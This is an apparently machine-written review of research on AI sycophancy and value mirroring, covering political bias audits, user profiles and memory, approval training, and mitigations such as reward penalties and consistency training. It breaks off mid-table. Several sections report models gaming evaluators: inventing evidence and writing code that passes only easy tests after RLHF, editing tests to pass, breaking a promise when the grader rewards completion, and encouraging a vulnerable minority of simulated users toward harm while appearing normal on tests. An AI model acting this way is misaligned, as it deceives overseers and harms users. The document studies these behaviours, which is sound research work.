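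When given only the description of the user, all 13 models moved towards the side it suggested, although the user had said nothing about the issue. The models that reacted most to identity tended to react least to stated opinions. For Llama 3.3 70B, switching the user's opinion from left to right moved the comment by 10.3 points, while switching the identity moved it by 4.6. For Kimi K2.5, switching the identity moved the comment by 15.8 points, but the model moved away from the opinions users stated.

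The two cues sometimes conflicted. When a user described as a committed conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved about seven points to the right. The size of this shift is uncertain because the judges agreed less when both cues were present. In such cases, the model mirrors a stereotype of the user rather than the opinion the user stated. A wrong guess about someone's values can backfire, as it did in Reinero and colleagues' climate experiments.

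### When the asker is also the evaluator

Researchers who audit models for political bias usually ask a fixed set of survey questions and place the answers on a left-right scale. The auditor both asks the questions and evaluates the answers, so a model that adapts to the auditor can change its score. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests whether this happens, using six models and 30,990 answers.

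When the prompt said nothing about the asker, the models' answers to 500 strongly partisan US survey questions were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of questions. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to between 14 and 43%, so every model went from leaning left to leaning right. Adding the equivalent sentence for a progressive Democrat instead raised the share to between 85 and 93%.

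The models' answers barely changed when the asker was introduced as a university researcher who audits AI. The models may have already assumed a similar asker. When they were asked to describe who was likely asking, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they were asked which answer that person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time.

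Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models accommodate an assumed auditor. The conservative sentence clearly affected the answers, but the evidence that models lean left by default because they imagine a researcher is weaker. A model's guess about what the asker wants may not have influenced its answer. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree and a student. Each introduction moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative sentence did, which suggests that much of the lean doesn't depend on the asker being an academic.

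The models may also have treated the sentence as a request for a conservative's answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed but argue it can't be the whole explanation, because the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right (r = 0.80). They say a model committed to left-wing views should have resisted such an instruction. But if every model obeyed and ended up in a similar conservative position, the ones that started further left would also have moved further. So the correlation doesn't show whether the models were mirroring the asker or following what they took to be an instruction.

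Auditors face the same practical problem either way. If a conservative auditor and a progressive colleague each mention their politics to the same model, the first could conclude that it leans right and the second that it leans left.

### Users whose values get a worse reception

Some results don't fit the pattern of mirroring. In POLI-SHIFT, Claude Haiku 5.5 initially gave no usable answer to 25.5% of prompts with a conservative biography, compared with 16.2% for liberal biographies and 11.9% for neutral ones. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 13.5% for conservative biographies and 3.1% for liberal ones. So conservative users sometimes got no answer where liberal users got a liberal-leaning one.

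*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in how models respond to arguments. The researchers reconstructed 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org, with a model in place of the original opponent, and ran nearly 150,000 more in which simulated users argued with a model for five turns. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position.

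Two such users might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the reach of the state. A model that only agreed with whoever was speaking would treat them alike, but these models seem to have had their own preference for one kind of reason. Fine-tuning on different political texts could largely remove or reverse the imbalance, so it isn't a fixed feature of language models. The four models were fairly old, and the simulated users' arguments may have differed in ways other than their politics.

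The evidence conflicts on whether models shift more easily toward one political side. Törnberg and Schimmel found much larger shifts to the right than to the left. In POLI-SHIFT, broadly liberal wording and assumptions moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, compared with 0.23 points for wording and assumptions from the other side. How far a model can move depends on where it starts, and the two studies used different baseline questions.

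### What do profiles and memory add?

Many chatbots now store information about their users, so a person's values can affect an answer even if the current message doesn't mention them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* studied 38 US college students who used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 messages each. Models then explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, once with the student's conversation history and once without it. Students saw both versions in random order and rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own political views.

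This is the only one of these studies in which real people judged answers against their own values. The history made no significant difference on average, adding 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and subtracting 0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Each model also guessed the student's politics, and the student rated its accuracy. But answers written with the history came closer to the student's views when the guess was better. They scored a quarter to half a point higher when the guess was very accurate than when the model declined to guess.

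Some of that increase may come from differences between students, because the analysis had no separate term for students who would have found any answer closer to their views, with or without the history. The students also rated how closely the answers matched their views, not how good the answers were, so we don't know whether they thought the closer answers were better.

The same study tested personal advice with ten scenarios adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A short memory profile based on the student's conversations raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points.

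Value mirroring probably doesn't explain this, or at least not most of it. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which may have encouraged agreement. How well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference. For some models, even unrelated conversations with no information about the student increased agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used better controls in their test of personalisation. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users, each meant to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim, and gave them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models must have been responding to the fit between the profile and the message, not just to the presence of a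 profile.

The increase appeared in every model, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It shrank when other text came between the profile and the message. The profile added 3.87 points after a long conversation about science and maths, but only 1.82 after a long conversation with the same user, perhaps because the model had already learned much of what the profile contained.

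A user's attitude to disagreement mattered more than the profile. With no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who welcomed it.

These results come closer than the political audits to showing lower quality, because the grader counted agreement only when the claim didn't deserve it. But a profile describes more than values, and the average covers factual claims as well as moral ones. Some claims were about personal experiences that nobody could verify. If a matching profile makes such a claim more believable, a little more agreement could be reasonable.

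### Which results survive the case for adaptation?

Adapting to the asker's values is often part of answering well. Suppose a councillor who worries about public spending and the food-bank volunteer both ask about the free bus passes. The councillor may want to know the cost per trip, while the volunteer may want to know who would still be left out. Both will find the answer easier to follow in terms they already use, and a model that used only its own moral vocabulary would be less useful to them. But both answers should give the same total of $14.4 million.

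Much of the observed mirroring is harmless by this standard. Claude serves people well when it is professional with those who want professionalism. The policy explanations for students are a less clear case, because the prompt asked for one policy and many were possible. Choosing a policy that suits the student makes the answer more relevant in a sense, but a student who saw only agreeable policies would learn less about the alternatives.

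POLI-SHIFT also tested questions with built-in assumptions, such as "How does immigration depress wages?" Switching to a question with the opposite assumption moved answers by 1.14 points on average, compared with 0.74 for a change of wording. But a model that explains how immigration could depress wages may just be answering the question. It should say so if the assumption is doubtful, but the score doesn't distinguish a helpful explanation from an endorsement.

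Changed verdicts, such as supporting military assistance to Israel for one asker and opposing it for another, are harder to defend than changed vocabulary. A model with no opinion of its own could reasonably work out what follows from each asker's values if it said "given your priorities", but a single choice on a five-point scale leaves no room for that caveat. The format probably exaggerates the problem, since reversals were much rarer in free text. But they still happened there, and a reader who receives only a verdict can't tell that another asker would have received the opposite one.

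Missing facts are the hardest to excuse. Fu and colleagues had their AI judges flag comments that ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one, and comments that left out one side's facts or arguments. Both problems became more common as the model learned more about the user:

| Information about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
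|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Political identity | 30% | 20% |
| Stated opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

A conservative and a progressive may want different emphases, but they need the same facts. The prompt asked the models for an opinion in no more than 200 words, which encourages one-sided comments, but it did so in all four conditions, so it can't explain the increase. The AI judges are a bigger concern because their scores for political stance correlated only moderately with human ratings (r = 0.63) in a check of 100 responses, and the judges may have been no more accurate at spotting omissions.

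One-sided answers exploit people's values only if they also win approval, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Chatbot Arena voters tended to favour answers that agreed with their moral claims, but readers of GPT-4.5's charity posts didn't rate the personalised ones any higher.

### Do newer models mirror less?

Some do, but others show little sign of it. GPT-5.1 was the only one of five models whose advice didn't become significantly more sycophantic with either a memory profile or a student's conversation history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' profiles barely affected Claude 4.6 Opus. On POLI-SHIFT's fixed scale, contested wording reversed at most 0.9% of the answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

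But GPT-6 Luna, another 2026 model, reversed 20.9% of its answers on the same test. Llama 4 Scout's answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 1.12 points, compared with 0.47 for the older Llama 3.1 8B, but the older model is also smaller and often refused to answer. The models' training methods differ in too many ways to tell what caused these contrasts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that the models' ranking changed with the type of cue.

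Letting a model reason before it answers may not help either. In Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, the two models that moved furthest to the right for a conservative asker, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, both reason before answering. POLI-SHIFT ran its closed models with reasoning turned off, so they might have done better with it on.

The type of test also affects which models look safe. Kimi K2.5, released in 2026, moved away from stated opinions, so a test that used only those would make it seem independent-minded. That test would not detect its reaction to a user's identity, which was the strongest among the 13 models that Fu and colleagues compared.

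## Is training on approval the cause?

Approval training is part of the cause, but most of the mirroring probably begins earlier. Experiments show this training can make a model agree with people more and can teach it to treat easily pleased users differently. But in three open models that researchers tested after each stage of training, most of the agreement appeared before preference training. There is much less evidence about evaluators' own values.

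### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns from users who reward bad answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made highly rated kinds of answer more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. The updated model then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle repeated.

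Some of these users asked about politics in ways that let the model infer their opinions, and they rewarded it for agreeing. The model often agreed with them even before this training, and by the end it strongly endorsed even their most extreme views. Because the users who asked the questions also evaluated the answers, the model could use hints about their values to predict what they would approve of.

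Other users told the model, which was acting as a therapist, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, all of them gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. Real users are unlikely to all respond the same way, so the researchers reduced the share who rewarded encouragement, eventually to 2%, and had everyone else reward sound advice. Short descriptions of the users presented the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

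The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice, which pleased both groups. Encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users, and encouraging nobody would have lost the approval of the rest. The same thing happened when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible, so the model could also tell the groups apart by other differences.

This behaviour was also hard to detect. On published tests for sycophancy, the model trained with such users making up 2% of the total scored about the same as the original. This is expected, because a test that doesn't contain the cue won't trigger the behaviour.

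The researchers prompted the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from bad feedback, but not how much of it real users give. The 2% result also concerns dependence on a therapist, not shared values. In the political conversations, where values mattered, every user rewarded agreement, so we don't know whether a small minority would have been enough.

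Williams and colleagues point out that a paid rater's values are harder for a model to exploit than a user's, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Unless the raters also write the prompts, its answers can only shift towards the values of the raters as a group.

### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the average case, in which a model has to please a mixed audience without knowing who is in it. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one experiment, a model wrote pairs of campaign statements based on a real candidate's biography. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 voters with different personalities, who each picked a statement from the pair. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the statements that won a majority, and in a second version also trained it to predict the voters'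 comments.

The trained models beat their original versions in 52 to 55% of contests, depending on the model and method. An AI judge also flagged more of their statements as populist, with the share rising from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. In one example, the original model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

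These changes are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same method. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, so no single model produced all three figures.

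It's also unclear whether values had anything to do with the extra votes. The new language suited the candidate's politics, but the voters were a mixed group and may have preferred it because it was more forceful. El and Zou checked their sales result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but they didn't do the same for the campaign statements.

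### What happened with real people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared evaluators' approval of a model's output with its correctness, before and after RLHF. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to check it.

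RLHF raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. The answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF with one of the reward models, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before and 65.1% after. They had a reason to be careful, because they earned $3 for a correct verdict on this task and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

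Because the starting model had only learned to imitate example answers, this comparison isolates the effect of the approval stage. But the model won approval by means other than appealing to the evaluators' values. On the reading task, it learned to select or invent evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming task, it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The reward on that task was a stand-in for human approval. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

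So approval can rise without quality. The experiment didn't test whether expressing the evaluators' values would have the same effect.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, is a well-known case outside the laboratory. The company released it on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

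Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it partly relied on the same kind of rating as the reward did. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

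This is the best evidence that approval training has increased sycophancy in a widely used product, but it comes from OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say how sycophantic the model was before any approval training. Its account shows that "approval training" covers rewards with opposite effects, since one reward seems to have restrained the sycophancy that another encouraged.

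### Does a model follow its grader or its user?

When the user is also the evaluator, a model that tries to help the user and a model that tries to score well can give the same answer. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to make the evaluator and the user want different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

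The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader's preference by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. If they had stated the preference in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised this as a test. One copy of the model learned that the program grading its code rewarded double quotation marks, while users preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then had both copies write code and checked which marks they used.

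Neither kind of quotation mark makes the program better, so if each copy uses the marks it believes the grader rewards, quality can't explain the choice. The researchers repeated the test with two other coding style choices. They also tested the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and against fictional European laws, which they expected to matter least. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no example to imitate.

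Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, as with users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change.

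The same method worked in a test with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. When the last version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it broke it 9% of the time. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

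The last version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The model's honesty therefore looks fragile, because it depended on what the model thought would score well.

Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to the question about evaluators' values, because it separates what the evaluator wants from what the asker wants. Suppose a finance officer asks for a plain memo on the bus passes, and the model has learned that its raters admire moral seriousness. A model that follows the officer's request would give only the cost, while one that follows its raters would add the line about a child's dinner. If o3's growing attention to the grader extended to human raters and their values, its later versions would be more likely to add that line.

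Nobody has shown that it extends that far. The grader in these experiments was a program that scored code, and a preference for double quotation marks is not a moral value. The run rewarded the model for its capabilities, so the result isn't direct evidence about RLHF. It also comes from a single run, and safety training might have changed the outcome.

The method has some independent support. Højmark and colleagues tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained by rewarding programs that passed tests. That version had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the gap in favour of the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method was less reliable with a model that the researchers had trained to please users. On three of four tests, it wrongly showed that model leaning slightly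 towards the grader. They think the training's effect was too weak, but a developer who saw such a result in an unfamiliar model would have no way to know it was wrong.

A model that acts on beliefs about its raters would also respond differently to safeguards than one with a fixed habit. If a developer replaced the raters, the first model might drop its moral language as soon as it learned of the change, and start again if it thought the old raters were back.

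### How much mirroring comes before approval training?

None of this shows where mirroring begins. Yang and colleagues looked for its origin in three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released a version from each major stage of training. They ran three benchmarks on each version. One measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another how often it sided with the user's stated opinions, and the third measured flattering or evasive replies to people who wanted personal advice.

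That gave nine comparisons between the version after supervised fine-tuning and the version after preference training. In all nine, the earlier version already scored at least 92% as high as the later one. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It made two of the three models less likely to abandon correct answers.

The results for opinions, which are the most relevant to value mirroring, are less reassuring. In this benchmark, a user gives a short biography and some beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The questions cover politics, philosophy and research on language technology. A model that ignored the user's opinions would agree with the user about half the time. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the user.

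| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models sided with the user more than 70% of the time before anyone trained them to answer questions. At that stage a model only continues text, and the most likely continuation of a conservative's biography may be a conservative's answer. A model could therefore mirror people without any reward for pleasing them.

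Preference training left SmolLM3's figure unchanged but raised OLMo 3's by 2.2 points and Tülu 3's by 7.2, from 84.8% to 92.0%. For Tülu 3, the share of answers that went against the user fell by nearly half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. The 92% statistic makes this change look minor because it is the ratio of 84.8 to 92.0.

OLMo 3 changed most in its last stage of training, which came after preference training. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that can be checked, such as solutions to maths problems. Agreement rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, and on the political questions alone from 75.2% to 93.0%. The cause is unknown, but agreement may have spread along with some other behaviour that earned rewards, as it did in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic models. The rise is evidence against the idea that mirroring is complete by the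 end of supervised fine-tuning.

The average sycophancy scores on personal advice hide changes in opposite directions. One part of that benchmark used stories from people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated the poster's feelings from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the share that accepted the poster's view of the situation from 87.7% to 70.5%.

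Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly examples from each training stage produced it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Within the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so preference training favoured the pattern even where the benchmark scores didn't rise.

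This measure is less convincing than the benchmarks. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring data was maths word problems, including one about a farmer named Mr Johnson weighing his cows. Such problems offer little opportunity for sycophancy. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples often included named people and cheerful words, so the scores may partly reflect style.

### Origin and amplification

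These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues provide good evidence that approval training didn't create most of the mirroring in their three models. The simulated-user experiments and the GPT-4o update suggest that such training can strengthen existing mirroring. Shapira and colleagues' theory allows for both. It also allows only a small increase in a model like SmolLM3, which already sided with the user 92% of the time.

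Supervised fine-tuning may also involve approval. AI models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the example answers for the three open models, and a new model that imitates those answers could pick up habits that earlier raters rewarded. OpenAI says that it also fine-tunes on answers from humans or existing models. Supervised fine-tuning can even be very close to training on approval directly. El and Zou's simpler method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that an audience chose the examples.

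Nobody has measured how much mirroring comes from training on approval. As a first check, Yang and colleagues used the same internal pattern to score pairs of human-written replies from Reddit. The reply that Reddit users preferred scored higher in only about 52% of pairs. That is a weak preference, and even this figure is uncertain because the pattern seems to be sensitive to style.

The open models are also an imperfect guide to commercial ones. They are small, and their developers did not have ratings from hundreds of millions of users. The names of some of their preference datasets, such as "llm_judged", suggest that AI models did part of the judging, so the preference stage may have relied less on human approval than its name implies. A developer who added ratings from politically engaged users might see a larger effect than Yang and colleagues did, since Bhatia and colleagues could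 change models' stances using preference pairs that differed in values.

The benchmarks could also miss a change from preference training that affects only a few kinds of user, because the average score could stay steady. Williams and colleagues' model looked normal on standard sycophancy tests while it encouraged 2% of its users to harm themselves.

Approval training can amplify value mirroring, particularly when the people asking the questions also rate the answers. But mirroring can occur without approval training, and approval training doesn't always increase it. Cleaning up the ratings would therefore have left most of the mirroring in a model like SmolLM3, but careful example answers wouldn't protect a model from a badly chosen reward later in training. The cause also affects who is responsible, because developers choose the example answers and can't blame them on users' taste for agreement.

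A stronger claim, that models learn their human raters' values and use them to win undeserved approval, still needs a direct test. Researchers could make two copies of a model after supervised fine-tuning and train each on ratings from a different group of people, choosing groups whose values are known and differ. Both groups would rate answers to the same questions, written by other people, so that the prompts revealed nothing about the raters. If each copy picked up its own raters' moral language, approval training would have caused the drift. If those raters then missed more errors in answers written in that language than in plain ones, the training would also have taught the model to exploit their values.

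## Does it help to hide the values at stake, or to subtract their effect?

Both approaches help against a model that adapts to each person, but neither does much about values that most of its raters share. Developers can hide value cues from the model, change who rates its answers, or correct what it learns from the ratings. Correcting what it learns has the best experimental support, though most of the experiments concern agreement with the asker rather than the rater's values.

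### Hiding cues from the model

The simplest step is to keep people's values out of the prompt. A developer can switch off stored profiles, or delete a line such as "as a conservative Republican" before the model reads the question. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a matching profile added about seven percentage points of inappropriate agreement, so leaving it out should avoid roughly that much. But a vegan would then have to mention her diet in every new conversation.

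Wording is harder to hide. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reversed some models' positions just by swapping one contested term for another. A filter could replace such terms with neutral ones, but contested terms often carry assumptions, so replacing them might also change the question. Sometimes the values are also an essential part of the question. For example, a Muslim who wants to buy a house without paying interest has to say so to get useful advice.

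Hiding cues during training can make a model drift toward the majority's values instead of adapting to each rater's. In the earlier example with values P and C, nearly every answer matched its rater's values when the prompt revealed them. Without the cue, 92% of answers were in the style of the 70% majority, so about 67% still matched (0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 8%). Raters in the majority saw little change, but only 8% of the answers shown to minority raters matched their values.

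### Changing who rates

A developer can also have strangers, rather than the people who wrote the prompts, rate the answers. In the earlier case, raters pick the answer that matches their own belief 60% of the time. Suppose the askers' belief is false and the base model agrees with it half the time. At β = 5, training on the askers' own ratings would raise agreement from 50% to 88%. Training on strangers' ratings would lower it from 50% to 23% if one in five strangers held the belief, but raise it to 77% if four in five did.

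Nobody seems to have tested the author-coupling conjecture directly by training matched models on the two kinds of rating. The closest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of three datasets, which can't settle whether the conjecture is true.

Independent raters can still bring the asker's values back in if they choose what to rate. The food-bank volunteer is more likely than most people to pick a memo about poverty from a list of tasks. Suppose 30% of the rater pool shares her values, but 70% of those who choose to rate the bus memos do. If raters prefer the memo in their own moral language 80% of the time, the warm memo wins 62% of comparisons among self-selected raters and only 38% under random assignment. Random assignment removes the self-selection, but the result still depends on the pool's values, which here count against the warm memo.

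*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people judge AI answers on political issues, recorded each participant's own position on four randomly selected issues. The random selection at least stops people from commenting only on the causes they care about, and recording their positions lets researchers compare approval from people on different sides.

A developer could also change the instructions it gives raters. Community Alignment asked raters about personal preference, but a developer who wants to know about accuracy could ask only about accuracy. No experiment, however, has given comparable raters the same answers under different instructions and measured how much their values still affected their ratings.

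Instructions may not be enough. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had to judge only whether an answer was correct, yet they accepted most of the wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Telling the volunteer to multiply 40,000 by $30 and then by 12 may help more than telling her to ignore her values.

### Subtracting agreement from the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. It lowers the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, by just enough to cancel the advantage that the raters gave them:

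r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y) × F(x)

Here A(x, y) is 1 if answer y agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. F(x) is 1 if prompt x signals a false belief and 0 otherwise, and λ(x) is the size of the penalty.

Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the average weight of agreeing answers divided by the average weight of corrections. Subtracting λ from an answer's reward multiplies its weight by e^(−βλ). The two effects cancel when e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, which gives

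λ(x) = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training wouldn't increase agreement anyway, and the penalty is zero.

In the example where agreeing answers win 55% of comparisons, they all have a reward 0.20 higher than corrections. The ratio m₁/m₀ is therefore e^(0.20β), and λ is 0.20 for any β. With the penalty, a model that starts by agreeing half the time still does so after training, whereas without the penalty it would agree 88% of the time at β = 10.

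The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so a clear one still scores higher than a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They also describe a simpler version with one penalty for all false-belief prompts, which only keeps agreement from rising on average.

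The penalty keeps agreement at its starting level but doesn't lower it. This is a serious limit if most mirroring begins before approval training, as it seems to in the open models Yang and colleagues studied. A model that already agreed with 92% of false beliefs would continue to do so.

Subtracting the effect also depends on a reliable detector of agreement. Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers, perhaps because they support the user's belief only through their choice of facts. Those answers keep their 0.20 advantage. At β = 10, they grow from 10% of all answers to 45%, and total agreement rises from 50% to 70%. Optimisation would then favour the agreement that is hardest to detect. False alarms matter too, and were the only errors Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader made in its main check.

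The developer must also know which prompts carry a false belief. This is often possible for factual questions, such as whether muscle turns into fat. But the developer can't look up F(x) for the belief that a decent city should pay for bus passes. If the developer sets F(x) to 1 for every prompt, the model will also agree less than it should with users who are right.

A developer could penalise moral language instead of agreement. In the earlier example of training on bus memos, warmth added 0.49 to a memo's reward, so subtracting 0.49 from the reward of every warm memo would reduce the share of warm memos at β = 5 from 92% to 50%. The share of memos with the right total would stay at 60%, because the raters still wouldn't be checking the total. The penalty would also produce a worse leaflet for the hospice charity that wants one in its own moral language.

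Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. OpenAI has used a related method. In a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the company says it scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and included the score in the training reward.

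### Measuring agreement without knowing the truth

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) measure sycophancy without judging whether the user is right. They remove the user's stated opinion from the prompt, get fresh answers, and have an AI judge decide whether the substance has changed. If a user favors free bus passes and the model agrees, for example, its agreement counts as sycophantic only if the model stops supporting the passes once the user's opinion is removed.

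This score is part of a larger reward, a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours. The researchers drew 329 such behaviours from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a statement of how Claude should behave, and used 89 in their experiments. They first chose the weights that best predicted how AI models, guided by the constitution, ranked a set of answers. These weights rewarded sycophancy, which the researchers could see and correct because sycophancy had its own weight. After they changed that weight to penalise sycophancy, the models they trained were substantially less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training.

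The same kind of reward also limited a bias that the researchers hadn't specifically tried to correct. When they trained ordinary reward models on preference data with a gender bias, the models largely reproduced it. Rewards based only on the scored behaviours reproduced much less of it. Such a reward can't directly favour moral language unless one of the behaviours measures it, though moral language could still affect the AI judge's other scores.

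The method requires extra answers for every comparison, and it treats every change of substance as suspect. If a councillor says he worries about spending, a good answer might give him more detail about costs, and the judge has to recognise that as good service.

### Rebalancing the ratings

Developers can also change the mix of ratings before training. Suppose raters favour agreement 70% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong, and users are right in 80% of the examples. A reward model that can't distinguish these cases will learn that agreeing answers win 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). If the developer reweights the data so that users are right half the time, agreeing answers win 50% of the time, and the model learns not to reward agreement in itself.

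Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of audit, with the data divided by whether the claim is valid, what it is about, and how open the user seems to disagreement. They didn't train a model on the rebalanced data, so we don't know how much it would help. Rebalancing would make the problem worse if it gave more weight to Chatbot Arena's comparisons on invalid moral claims, because voters strongly favoured agreement with those claims. The developer would have to give those comparisons less weight or replace them.

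Rebalancing the raters' values may do more to reduce drift. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a pool with a different mix of groups would produce a different slant. But the developer has to choose the mix, and any slant toward values that every group shares would remain.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong option and trained the model to give its original answer. In a second method, they trained the model's internal activity on the two prompts to match. For comparison, they also used direct preference optimization (DPO), with the model's answer to the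 plain question as preferred and its answer to the altered question as rejected.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on questions from a different test.

| Model | Before | Matching answers | Matching internal activity | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
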